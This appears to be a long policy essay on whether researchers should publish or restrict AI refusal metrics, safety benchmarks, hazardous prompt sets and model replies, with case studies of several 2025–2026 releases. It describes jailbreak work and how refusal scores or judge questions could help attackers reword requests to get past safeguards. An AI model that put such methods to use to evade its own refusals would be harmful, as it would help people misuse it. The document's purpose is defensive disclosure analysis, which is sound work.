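In Swire's model, disclosure is most attractive in the open-source case and least attractive in the military one. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, calls the model "semi-mathematical" because its quantities are only ever high or low. The model can't settle close cases, but it helps identify the facts that matter.

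The value of secrecy depends partly on whether attackers can easily make repeated attempts. A hidden trap works best against the first person to meet it, whereas attackers can test a firewall or a popular program again and again, and learn from each attempt. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* says secrecy "doesn't help much" when an attacker can easily probe a system. Language models mostly fit this description because the same model answers millions of people and another attempt costs little. Account monitoring makes probing harder on hosted models, but not on open-weight ones.

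Swire also has a variable for how much an attacker learns from each attempt, which a metric could increase. A judge's label adds little to what the attacker can already read in the reply, but anyone able to compute the log-odds of a refusal could learn more. The open-source assumption that disclosure gives attackers little help is therefore easy to defend for a formula or a total, but harder for detailed scores on individual prompts.

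The open-source position also assumes that disclosure improves the design of defences. This depends partly on whether outsiders have the necessary expertise. For refusal metrics they clearly do, since university teams and independent researchers build many of them. Publication should therefore improve the metrics, but better metrics improve the safeguards only if developers can act on the results.

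A third assumption is that disclosure spreads good defences to people who need them. Swire concludes that this benefit is greatest when there are many third-party users, when nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and when no hierarchy can make them adopt a fix. An army benefits less because it knows who its soldiers are and can give them orders. Academics, customers, auditors and thousands of developers who adapt open-weight models could use a refusal metric, and no one has a list of them. If a researcher finds a specific weakness in one company's hosted model, however, the researcher can tell the company privately and the company can fix it for everyone. Swire's conditions thus favour publishing measurement tools more than publishing particular failures.

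### Whether defenders can act on what they learn

The argument for publishing is weak if defenders can't use the information. A developer who learns that a model refuses badly may have no good remedy, whereas an army can abandon a broken cipher. Training against over-refusal can make a model more willing to answer unsafe prompts. In tests by Hong and colleagues, a simple filter on the replies of hosted models cut the rate of harmful answers from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points. Developers also can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. If disclosure helps attackers immediately and defenders late or never, refusal metrics belong in Swire's military case.

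In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) test whether models that answer questions from supplied documents decline when those documents are flawed, for example when they give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. The researchers wrote 176 recipes for introducing such flaws, and they recognise that someone could adapt the recipes to make deployed systems less reliable. They still planned to release their code and data in full, because they believed openness would speed up robust defences "more quickly than potential misuse can proliferate".

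They don't measure either speed, so this is a forecast. They do have evidence that developers could act on their results. Training on preferred and rejected answers made OLMo-2, a family of open models, better at declining for the right reason than ordinary fine-tuning did, with a 3.4-fold gain at one size. Its best score was still only 19.3%, compared with 73.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet, the top model on that test. Models that rarely missed a needed refusal also tended to decline too many good questions. GPT-4o, for example, missed just 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. It is also unclear whether their forecast applies to safety refusals, where an attacker may want something much more dangerous than an unreliable answer.

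Publishing a test can also spoil it, because developers may train on the questions. Muhamed and colleagues propose publishing a method that uses recipes to generate new questions for each round of testing. For a fixed set of n questions, they prove that the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2n(ε − Δ)²), where Δ is how far the test has drifted from what it should measure. With 1,600 questions and ε set to five percentage points, this limit is about 0.07% without drift and 56% with three points of drift. With five points of drift, there is no guarantee. Ten rounds with 1,600 new questions each would keep the limit below 1%. However, Muhamed and colleagues admit that a developer could still train a model on the patterns in the recipes, and new questions from the same recipes would not reveal this.

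Some evidence suggests that companies respond to published weaknesses. After Chao and colleagues released their jailbreak prompts, the success rate of one attack on OpenAI's GPT models fell substantially, to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. A popular hand-written jailbreak failed on every request to the GPT models but still worked on Vicuna, an open-weight model. Neither result shows that full publication was necessary. Chao and colleagues had shared their prompts with leading AI companies beforehand, so private notice may have been enough. The companies were also responding to jailbreaks rather than to a metric.

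Defences also differ in how much they reduce a model's usefulness. On five open-weight models, Hong and colleagues found that a method that assesses each request's risk reduced harmful replies from 37.9% to 6.9%, while lowering multiple-choice accuracy by only 4.0 points. It lowered scores more on tests of following detailed instructions, but far less than the simple filter did. Developers who can compare defences in this way can look for one that gives strong protection while keeping the model useful.

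People can also act on a refusal measurement without fixing the model. A developer can delay a release, and a customer can choose a different model or keep the current one away from sensitive work. These decisions require a refusal figure that people outside the company can trust, which open code and data provide. The decisions don't prevent misuse of an open-weight model with weak refusals by people who already have copies.

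## The case for restricting access

People who favour restricting access start from the fact that researchers can't take back a refusal metric once they publish it, whereas they can still publish one they have withheld. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) gives the example of high-risk biological data, which nobody can recall once it is on the open web. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, similarly argue that once a developer has openly shared all of a model's components, some version will probably always be available, and users can strip out its safeguards.

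Published scores can show where an open-weight model's refusals are weak. The developer can train a better version, but people can keep running the old one indefinitely, and the scores will still describe it. If the model is hosted, the researcher can tell the company privately. Publishing the scores before the company fixes the weakness would mostly inform people who can't fix it.

Another reason for caution is that later versions of a method may be more dangerous than the first. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, recommend considering the whole family of methods that is likely to follow from a paper. When OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, some critics objected that its output was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation, but other teams soon built models that were easier to steer. Similarly,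 BioRefusalAudit's divergence score may not help attackers much today, but a validated successor might. This argument alone would justify withholding almost anything, so people who make it also need to explain which information is dangerous and to whom.

### Bostrom's information hazards

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument. It defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a capable person can work them out. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent fact or idea, even one that is already public.

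A list of prompts with their scores could be a data hazard. The idea that scores could guide the rewording of prompts is a mild idea hazard, which DeLeeuw spread by warning about it. The attention hazard matters most here because it is a reply to the argument that anyone can already query the model. An adversary has many things to try, most of which won't work, so pointing out the few promising ones shortens the search even if anyone could have found them. Bostrom adds that the better defenders become at focusing on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. Evaluators want refusal metrics to help them focus in this way. This hazard comes from a metric's results rather than its formula.

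Defenders can also create the information that helps their enemies. Bostrom's example is military research, where a country may develop a weapon, lose the blueprints to spies and end up facing its own invention. Similarly, an evaluator who compiles a table of a model's weakest refusals creates information that attackers could use.

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because the benefits of information may be much greater. He warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, which is a good reason to be suspicious if a company cites safety when withholding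 an unflattering refusal rate. His categories show how a publication could do harm, but he doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to judge whether a particular publication would help attackers or defenders more. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which researchers had borrowed arguments for openness from computer security. They doubt that these arguments hold for AI research. The arguments often work for software flaws, they say, because a vendor can usually write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically.

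#### What attackers gain

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider counterfactual possession, or whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. Attackers would almost certainly get a phrase list, a formula or a set of judge instructions this way. A large set of scores on prompts written by experts is harder to reproduce, although one attacker who managed it could share the results. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing, and think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a fair challenge to designers of refusal metrics, because their tests may together reveal a good deal even if each one adds little to the last.

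The second factor is whether attackers can absorb and apply what they read. This depends partly on whether the publication gives them everything they need. A refusal metric doesn't, because it only scores attempted attacks and attackers still have to produce them. The second factor also depends on how easily defensive knowledge transfers to attack. Refusal metrics seem riskier in this respect, because evaluators and attackers want the same measurement.

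Shevlane and Dafoe cite a similar problem with Grover, a model that researchers built to generate fake news so they could study how to detect it. When the researchers used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make such a detector freely available. Someone could use a published refusal monitor as a filter in the same way, but the experiment tested detection of machine-written text, so it is only suggestive.

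The people who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use it but not to have managed without it. They expect code to be especially useful to less capable people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. This is the best argument for withholding a ready-made score. A person who couldn't design a grading scheme might be able to run someone else's, and could then search for weak points much faster than by reading every reply. The argument was stronger in 2020, before language models could write such code on request.

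#### What defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same two questions about defenders and add three more: how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. For a refusal metric, the answers depend on who has the model's weights.

| Factor | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Would defenders know anyway? | The company probably would, from its own tests | The developer might; people who adapt the model often would not |
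| Can they use the knowledge? | The company can; customers can mainly avoid the model or add filters | The developer and skilled users can |
| Will more people work on a solution? | Outsiders can suggest changes but not make them | Anyone with the skills can study and retrain a copy |
| Is there an effective solution? | Retraining, filters and account monitoring, often at some cost in usefulness | Retraining and filters, which a malicious user can undo or leave out |
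| How hard is it to spread? | Easy, since the company can change its own servers | Hard, since every user must replace their copy and attackers won't |

The last row is the most troubling for open-weight models. Shevlane and Dafoe compare software flaws with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. It let an attacker work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The researcher knew of no simple, fully effective remedy except abandoning master keys, which would have meant changing the locks one building at a time. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. A building's owner at least wants its locks to work, but a person who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to install a repair.

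Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason only partly applies to refusals, because they were thinking of attacks on social habits that society can't easily give up, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. A company can change how its model refuses, even if doing so takes time and has side effects. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out the benefits of openness other than preventing misuse, and they describe their framework as only one input to a decision. Their factors support a reasonable case for withholding detailed results about a particular open-weight model's weaknesses, but very little case for withholding a formula. When the potential harm is greater, disclosure has both larger risks and larger benefits, so a metric for biology refusals deserves more caution than the Refusal Index.

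### Current proposals in biology

#### The Biosecurity Data Level framework

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, propose grading pathogen data by how much it could help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. A companion paper by an overlapping group, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describes the five levels:

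| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
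| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Enhanced versions of such traits, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what models can do. Leaving viral data out of training made two biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2, worse at tasks involving viruses. When some of the companion paper's authors later trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting other such sequences. The authors call this evidence early and their levels preliminary.

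The framework covers data for training biology models, not tools for evaluating them, and the proposed rules would apply only to newly created data. DeLeeuw describes the restrictions on BioRefusalAudit's most sensitive prompts as consistent with it, but those prompts are test questions rather than pathogen data. The framework's reasoning is also hard to apply to refusal metrics. Bloomfield and colleagues want to control data because it takes money and expertise to produce, whereas computing power and code are widely available. A refusal metric's formula and code take little of either to produce. Only a large, expert-made collection of prompts or scores resembles the data they want to protect.

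#### NTI's managed-access framework

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They assign biological AI tools to four risk levels and set stricter conditions for obtaining the full model than for using it through an API, which lets people send requests to a hosted model without receiving a copy.

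| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

A provider might check a user's email address and affiliation to establish legitimacy. For higher levels of access, it might also check government identification, publications or grant documents. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a similar three-tier system modelled on banks' rules for preventing money laundering. It argues that keyword filters and content-based refusals are poorly suited to biology, where novel threats can escape detection.

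NTI's framework covers tools that are trained on biological data and make biological predictions or designs. A metric for a general-purpose language model is outside this definition, and DeLeeuw calls BioRefusalAudit a measurement tool distinct from such access systems. But one of Carter and Butchello's case studies involves a similar risk. A small international organisation has a tool for testing the screening meant to catch dangerous orders for synthetic DNA, along with records of what the screening caught and missed. It wants to share these materials so that others can improve the screening, but it is considering identity checks and a signed agreement because the materials could also help someone evade detection. The tool falls within the framework because it designs biological sequences, not because it tests a safeguard. Still, the organisation's worry about its record of failures would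 apply equally to a list of prompts that a model failed to refuse.

### The burden on independent researchers

Access rules mainly constrain people willing to follow them. A capable attacker can build a refusal metric without permission, while an independent researcher has to apply and wait. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees said some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear funding cuts or intimidation. DeLeeuw, who has no institution, built BioRefusalAudit largely on consumer hardware, and a system that relies on institutional email addresses would serve such researchers poorly.

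Delay is another drawback. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post, considers how their proposal would have worked early in the pandemic. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, but this may not help in the first days, before anyone knows how serious an outbreak is.

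Supporters of restriction can reply that it is a mistake to focus on the most capable attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers, many of whom have far less talent and computing power than a state. A restriction that doesn't affect an intelligence agency could still stop a larger number of less skilled people. Supporters can also reduce the burden on honest users. Bloomfield and colleagues call for clear rules, guaranteed deadlines, appeals to a neutral body and public funding for secure computing facilities. Carter and Butchello note that API access can reach more people than an open download, because users need less expertise and no powerful hardware of their own.

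This reply is more convincing for biological data than for most refusal metrics. Running an access system takes staff, legal advice and hosting, which would be hard to justify for a phrase list. Restricting evaluation code would inconvenience independent researchers but barely slow an attacker. The case for restriction is stronger for detailed results on hazardous prompts written by experts, because those would be expensive for an attacker to reproduce and many researchers can do their work without seeing every item.

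## Publishing some parts and holding back others

Researchers can decide separately whether to publish the formula, scoring code, judge instructions, prompt set, replies, scores, and any components they trained, such as a judge model. The best arguments for openness concern formulas and code, while the best arguments for restriction concern hazardous prompts and detailed results, so the two sides may disagree less than they seem to.

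For each part, a team can ask what it would give attackers that they don't already have, how long someone would need to rebuild it, and what evaluators would lose without it. The answers sometimes depend on what else the team publishes. For example, a list of hazardous prompts shows what a test covers and a column of scores shows how often a model failed, but publishing both shows which requests the model will answer. Without the prompts, the scores are far less useful to someone rewording requests to avoid refusals.

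Teams can also hold back only some of a component, such as the annotations in a dataset. Yuan and colleagues could have published their over-refusal prompts without marking the likely trigger words. Others could still have measured over-refusal, but the triggers would have been a little harder to find. They published the markings, but recommended that any release include conservative defaults, usage guidelines and notes on known failures.

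### What five releases withheld

Recent releases differ in which materials they published and which they held back. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biology research requests. (Muhamed and colleagues have a different benchmark with the same name.) *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested safeguards against requests related to weapons, terrorism and crime. The divergence score comes from DeLeeuw's BioRefusalAudit. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help with legitimate security work while refusing to help with attacks.

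The fifth release raises the same problem, though it isn't a refusal metric. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) studies how often copies of a model talk each other out of a correct answer. The test includes probes, short messages that argue for a particular answer, often a wrong one. These probes measure how easily a model gives way, but someone could also use them to mislead it.

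| Release | Public | Withheld or restricted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidener and colleagues | 141 main prompts and the code; identifiers, hashes and classifications for 15 control prompts | Texts of the control prompts and full replies to them | Misuse |
| Knight and colleagues | 500 adversarial prompts, with harmless counterparts and scoring questions | The other 510 of 1,010 prompts | Developers might train on them |
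| DeLeeuw | Code, 53 prompts, three trained autoencoders and scores for all 75 prompts | 22 prompts closest to a hazard | Misuse |
| Li, Liu and Yuen | Code, summary tables, milder probes and a table of 6,925 debates without their text | Probes that push wrong answers, tuned phrasings and full transcripts | Misuse |
| Saebo and colleagues | Benchmark and code, under terms that limit their use | No trained models released | Misuse |

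The control prompts in the biology benchmark are requests that any well-calibrated model should refuse. For each one, Weidener and colleagues published an identifier, a reference to the database record behind it, flags for five eligibility criteria and a classification of how each model responded. They also published a hash, a short code computed from the prompt's text. Changing a single letter would change the hash, so someone who obtains a prompt through what they call "approved channels" can check that it is the original. They don't explain in their disclosure statement what those channels are.

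Knight and colleagues held back about half of the FORTRESS prompts so that developers couldn't train on them, and they planned to release them later. The private set works well for that purpose. If a model refused 95% of the public prompts but only 80% of similar private ones, evaluators would suspect that its developer had trained on the public set. Holding back prompts does little to prevent misuse, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can choose from the 500 public ones.

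For each adversarial prompt in FORTRESS, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no scoring questions to judge whether a reply would help someone cause that particular harm. General judge instructions define a refusal, but questions this specific may partly describe an answer that would help an attacker. Knight and colleagues limited the benchmark to unclassified information, which reduces the risk, and the questions let others score replies consistently. A team working on more dangerous material might publish the general instructions and restrict the specific questions.

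#### When the restriction covers the wrong part

The restrictions on BioRefusalAudit don't match the misuse DeLeeuw warns about. Someone using divergence scores to reword prompts would need the scoring code and a trained autoencoder, which are both public. They could write their own prompts, so the 22 restricted ones would help only as a starting point. DeLeeuw also says the prompts were written to suit a university biology lecture and that no public tier contains synthesis or enhancement instructions.

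The public dashboard also includes scores, response labels and warning flags for the restricted prompts. This is a reasonable compromise if readers can't match the scores to the restricted texts. The same arrangement would be less reasonable for a validated successor, because anyone with access to the restricted prompts could combine them with the public scores to find the model's weakest refusals.

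#### Replies can be more dangerous than prompts

Saebo and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for treating replies separately. Security experts rated each software vulnerability in the researchers' benchmark by how much a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration of the flaw) would help someone build a working attack. Two models then tried to build working attacks with and without a proof of concept. At the highest rating, having one raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 of 27 tasks, and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 21 to 26. At the lowest rating, having one produced no successes on the nine tasks the researchers added for this comparison.

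A successful reply can save an attacker real work even when the request was easy to write. But withholding only the replies that a judge labels compliant wouldn't be enough. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which a model or its provider's filter refused a task but working attack material remained in the model's workspace. A team that published every "refused" record in full could release such material by accident.

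### Whether licences deter misuse

DeLeeuw released BioRefusalAudit under the Hippocratic License 3.0, a software licence with human-rights conditions, and believes this is the licence's first use in biosecurity AI research. Under common permissive licences such as MIT or Apache, someone who used divergence scores to get past refusals would not breach the licence. The Hippocratic License forbids using the software for activities that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibits, and the licence provides for a civil remedy. DeLeeuw added 13 optional modules to the licence and considers the one on military use the most significant for this project.

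The licence is unlikely to deter someone already planning a serious crime. A person who would risk prison for making a biological weapon has little reason to fear a civil claim over software. DeLeeuw would also have to discover the misuse, identify the person and pay for a lawsuit. The licence restricts purposes more than techniques, so an observer might not be able to tell someone using the scores to improve a safeguard from someone using them in the same way to defeat it.

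Copyright licences generally cover code and text but not the mathematical ideas behind them, so a programmer could reimplement the divergence score from the published formula without being bound by the software's licence. DeLeeuw released the 53 public prompts under CC-BY-4.0, which mainly requires credit and has no human-rights conditions comparable to those on the software.

Licences are more useful against organisations that have something to lose. Li, Liu and Yuen prohibit people who receive their restricted files from redistributing them or using them to fine-tune persuasion systems for the public. A company building such a system would probably have lawyers, customers and a reputation to protect, so it might well obey. A licence can also set clear rules for researchers who want to behave responsibly but are unsure what is acceptable.

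Saebo and colleagues depend more heavily on this kind of cooperation. They release their benchmark only for lawful, authorised safety research and warn against unauthorised testing. They acknowledge that malicious people could use it to study models' limits or practise attacks, but they think this is unlikely. Breaking into computers without permission is already illegal in most countries, so the terms do little more to deter someone willing to do it. Their promise not to release trained models also adds little protection, because their work consists of testing existing models.

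Their choice is easier to defend because much of the material was already public. Of the 430 tasks, 342 came from Exploit-DB and Vulhub, two public collections of software vulnerabilities, and the rest came from existing benchmarks. The expert ratings are newer and could help someone choose which flaws to pursue. An attacker could often guess a rating from the vulnerability's description, but having 430 ratings already sorted would save time.

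Restrictive licences also burden honest users. DeLeeuw first describes the military module as banning use in autonomous weapons and related targeting, and then as banning use as a component of any weapons system. A biodefence laboratory with military funding would have to study the licence itself, or ask a lawyer, before running the tool. Some laboratories would choose a different tool instead.

### Whether restricted sets stay restricted

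In a gated release, people must identify themselves or accept conditions before they receive the files. For the restricted part of BioRefusalAudit, DeLeeuw requires a signed attestation, which doesn't show that the signer will keep the promise. Li, Liu and Yuen have a stricter process, in which applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended research use, promise not to redistribute the material, and acknowledge the licences of the benchmarks that supplied the questions. An "artifact steward" judges each request against stated research-use criteria and aims to reply within ten business days. Rejected applicants receive a short reason and can apply again, and the team keeps an access log.

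The papers came out with the releases, too early to show how well these gates work. Evidence would include how many people applied, how many the team rejected, and whether copies appeared elsewhere. An access log could help trace a leak, but only if each copy is distinguishable or few people have copies.

Restricted files are more likely to leak as more people get access to them. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the files in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n recipients, or about 10% for ten recipients and 63% for a hundred. The 1% is only an illustration, but the same problem arises at any rate above zero. If the whole research community has access, the files are likely to leak eventually. Restricting access enough to make leaks rare may exclude many people who could use the material well.

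#### Leaks from the paper itself

Researchers can also weaken an access restriction by publishing related material openly. Li, Liu and Yuen restrict access to the probes that argue for wrong answers, but an appendix to their paper prints the basic wording for all four strengths of argument. The restriction therefore protects mainly the tuned phrasings and the debate transcripts. Publishing the basic wording may be deliberate, since readers need some idea of what the test measures, but it makes the restriction less effective than the release table suggests.

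A hash can't be turned back into the text, but someone who guesses the text exactly can still use the hash to confirm the guess. This is hardly a concern for a long, original prompt, but Weidener and colleagues generated their control prompts from a few fixed templates and public database records, which makes them easier to guess. A team can prevent this by adding a long random string to each prompt before computing its hash, and sharing the string only with people who have access to the text.

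#### Rebuilding what a team withheld

Li, Liu and Yuen concede that "a determined adversary can reconstruct similar probe sets" even with the gate in place. They published anyway because they think a transparent test is worth more than the small advantage it gives attackers. They describe the gate as a way to limit casual reuse, which is a more realistic aim than stopping everyone.

The effort behind the other releases gives a rough idea of how much a gate can delay someone. DeLeeuw built BioRefusalAudit, including its prompts, over a weekend, so withholding 22 of the prompts would not delay a skilled person for long. Knight and colleagues' expert testers worked with the models for less than four weeks, from March 24 to April 18, 2025. A well-funded group could repeat that, but most individuals lack a team of experts. CyberDualEval required 1,290 ratings from three security researchers, which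 would also take an individual considerable time.

These comparisons have limits, since people can rebuild something faster once they know it is possible and have read how others did it. Language models can also write many prompts quickly, but an expert may still have to check whether the prompts are realistic and hazardous. Even so, the figures suggest that restricting access is most useful for material that took scarce experts many hours to produce.

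### What withheld prompts cost in reproducibility

Withholding prompts makes a result harder to check and update. Weidener and colleagues intend their benchmark to track new models. Anyone can run the 141 public prompts on a new model, but without the 15 control prompts, outsiders can't check whether the model refuses the requests it most clearly should. They can write their own controls from the published criteria, but the results won't be strictly comparable.

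Readers of the public records for the control prompts also have to take several things on trust. A hash shows that a text hasn't changed, but not that it was a good test. Three of the five eligibility criteria required human judgement, which readers can't repeat without the prompts. They can't check the labels either, because the team also withheld the replies. The labelling program looks for refusal phrases in the first 600 characters of each reply. It agreed with a panel of judge models on 97.3% of a 150-item sample, but that sample came from the main benchmark, not the control prompts.

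Public labels can help readers resolve inconsistencies in a paper. Weidener and colleagues define strict refusal in their methods as direct refusals plus unresponsive replies, but in their results as direct plus indirect refusals. Their totals give a rate of 30.4% under the first definition and 30.2% under the second. The difference is small overall but could be larger for an individual model. Readers can calculate both versions from the published data for the main prompts, but the data for the control prompts show only whether each response was a refusal.

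Li, Liu and Yuen found a good way to reduce this drawback. They published a table of 6,925 debates that records whether each answer was right and how the group's agreement changed, but leaves out the text. Readers can use it and the other public files to rebuild the main results without querying any model. However, they can't repeat every check without the restricted transcripts. For example, they would need the transcripts to repeat a check in which the researchers applied a stricter rule for extracting answers from text, and 55 of the 957 debates it could classify moved to a different category.

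A team that withholds material also needs to preserve it. Li, Liu and Yuen left nine Anthropic and OpenAI models out of one comparison because they no longer had the individual records from an earlier run. They had failed to keep the data rather than chosen to restrict it, but such losses are more serious in a private archive because nobody else has a copy. If the tested model was hosted and its developer has since changed or retired it, the team may not be able to reproduce the replies.

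### What conferences require

Researchers often publish refusal metrics at academic conferences, and these conferences can influence what they release. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, ethics and effects on society (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors don't have to include a section called "broader impacts", but they should consider possible harm somewhere in the paper.

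The copy that Li, Liu and Yuen completed contains the current questions. One is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and its guidance lists gated release and monitoring as possible ways to reduce harm. Another is whether the authors describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. According to the guidance, effective safeguards are difficult, but authors should make a good-faith effort. They can answer "not applicable" if they think their work poses no such risk.

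The safeguards question covers data and models, so it applies to a refusal metric's prompt set or trained judge, but not clearly to a formula or scoring program. Researchers could therefore answer "not applicable" for code that makes it easier to search for weak refusals, though they would still have to consider that use under the question about negative effects.

A third question is whether the paper provides open access to its data and code. Li, Liu and Yuen answered "No" and explained which files they had restricted. Under the guidance, that answer is acceptable, and reviewers can't reject a paper merely for omitting code unless the code is central to its contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. Teams that propose a refusal benchmark therefore have less freedom to withhold their code than teams that only use one. This seems sensible, since code is usually one of the safer parts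 to publish and one of the most useful for checking a result.

The NeurIPS code of ethics asks authors to make artifacts accessible enough for outside scrutiny, but also to release high-risk models with safeguards and to state the intended use of data and models in a licence. Authors can partly reconcile these aims by submitting code and data to reviewers, who must keep them confidential. Reviewers could then inspect hazardous prompts that the public can't see, although many will lack the time or expertise to test them thoroughly.

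USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, requires final papers for its 2026 meeting to include two appendices of up to one page each, "Ethical Considerations" and "Open Science". The first must analyze the ethics of the work based on its stakeholders, the people and groups it might affect, or justify using another approach. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that every submission must include such an analysis, and attributes requirements like this to concern that security research can itself cause harm, for example by disclosing tools that help malicious people.

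The requirement seems more specific than the previous year's guidance. In 2025, USENIX required authors to think carefully about ethics but offered its guidelines only as a possible starting point. For a refusal metric, the stakeholders might include the developer of a model that scores badly, users who receive unnecessary refusals, independent evaluators, and people a successful attack could injure. Considering each group makes it harder to discuss risk and benefit only in general terms, but a team still has to decide how to weigh one group's interests against another's.

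Neither conference can do much about material already online. NeurIPS provides a format for preprints, which researchers can post before peer review. It can reject a paper that violates its ethics code or revoke the paper's publication status, but neither penalty would undo the release of a dataset. The requirements are most useful if a team works through them before its first public release.

### A hypothetical release

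Suppose a university team has built a test of how models refuse chemistry requests. The test contains 400 harmless questions that sound alarming and 100 hazardous requests that paid chemists spent several months writing. The team has tested four hosted models and two open-weight ones, using the refusal rate and the log-odds that a reply opens with a refusal. It has also trained a small judge model to label replies.

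The team should publish the formulas. Both are simple, anyone could rebuild them, and readers need them to interpret the results.

The team should also publish the scoring code under a permissive licence. Outsiders could then find bugs like the one in BioRefusalAudit's first run, and publication would help attackers little because they could easily write or generate similar code. If the team's software includes a tool that automatically rewords prompts to lower their refusal scores, the team should leave it out, because it searches for ways around a safeguard and nobody needs it to check the reported scores.

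The general judge instructions should be public because small changes to them can alter the results. If the chemists also wrote questions describing what a useful answer to each hazardous request would contain, those questions should be restricted along with the prompts.

The team could publish 350 of the prompt set's harmless questions and keep 50 private to detect whether developers have trained on the public ones. It should share the 100 hazardous requests only with approved applicants, because writing them took scarce expertise. The public files could describe the broad topics and selection criteria of these requests, and include hashes of them computed with a random string. To avoid excluding independent researchers, the team could accept a reference from someone who knows the applicant's work instead of requiring a university affiliation, and promise a decision within ten business days.

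The team can publish replies to the harmless questions after checking them for anything unexpected. It should keep all replies to the hazardous requests in secure storage, including those the judge labelled as refusals, since some of these may contain harmful details. Approved researchers can usually generate new replies from the gated prompts. To support its published figures, the team could ask an independent chemist to label a random sample of the stored replies and report how often those labels match the judge's.

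The team should publish scores for individual harmless questions, since developers can use them to correct over-refusal. Scores for individual hazardous requests should be available only with the prompts, under the same access restrictions. The public paper can give totals for each model and broad topic, but the team should combine topics that contain only two or three requests, because a total for so few could reveal how a model responded to each one. The team should report any serious weakness in a hosted model to its developer before publishing the totals.

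The trained judge is probably safe to publish because it only labels replies, and a general-purpose model could do much the same job. It might not be safe if the team had built it by fine-tuning a text-generating model on the hazardous replies, because that model might reproduce parts of them. In that case, the team could retrain it without those replies or keep it private.

Whether to restrict access to the hazardous requests depends most on how hard they were to produce. If the chemists had written them in an afternoon from textbook headings, the team would have little reason to restrict access, because doing so would inconvenience evaluators and delay an attacker by only an afternoon.

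## Telling developers before publishing a weakness

In coordinated disclosure, researchers who find a weakness in a model tell its developer before publishing and allow time for a fix. For example, researchers might use a refusal metric to find a way of wording hazardous requests that a hosted model rarely declines. If they published that wording immediately, attackers could use it until the developer fixed the weakness. Waiting a few weeks or months can therefore prevent much of the harm. Delaying the metric itself would only postpone any harm it might do, because developers have nothing to fix before it comes out.

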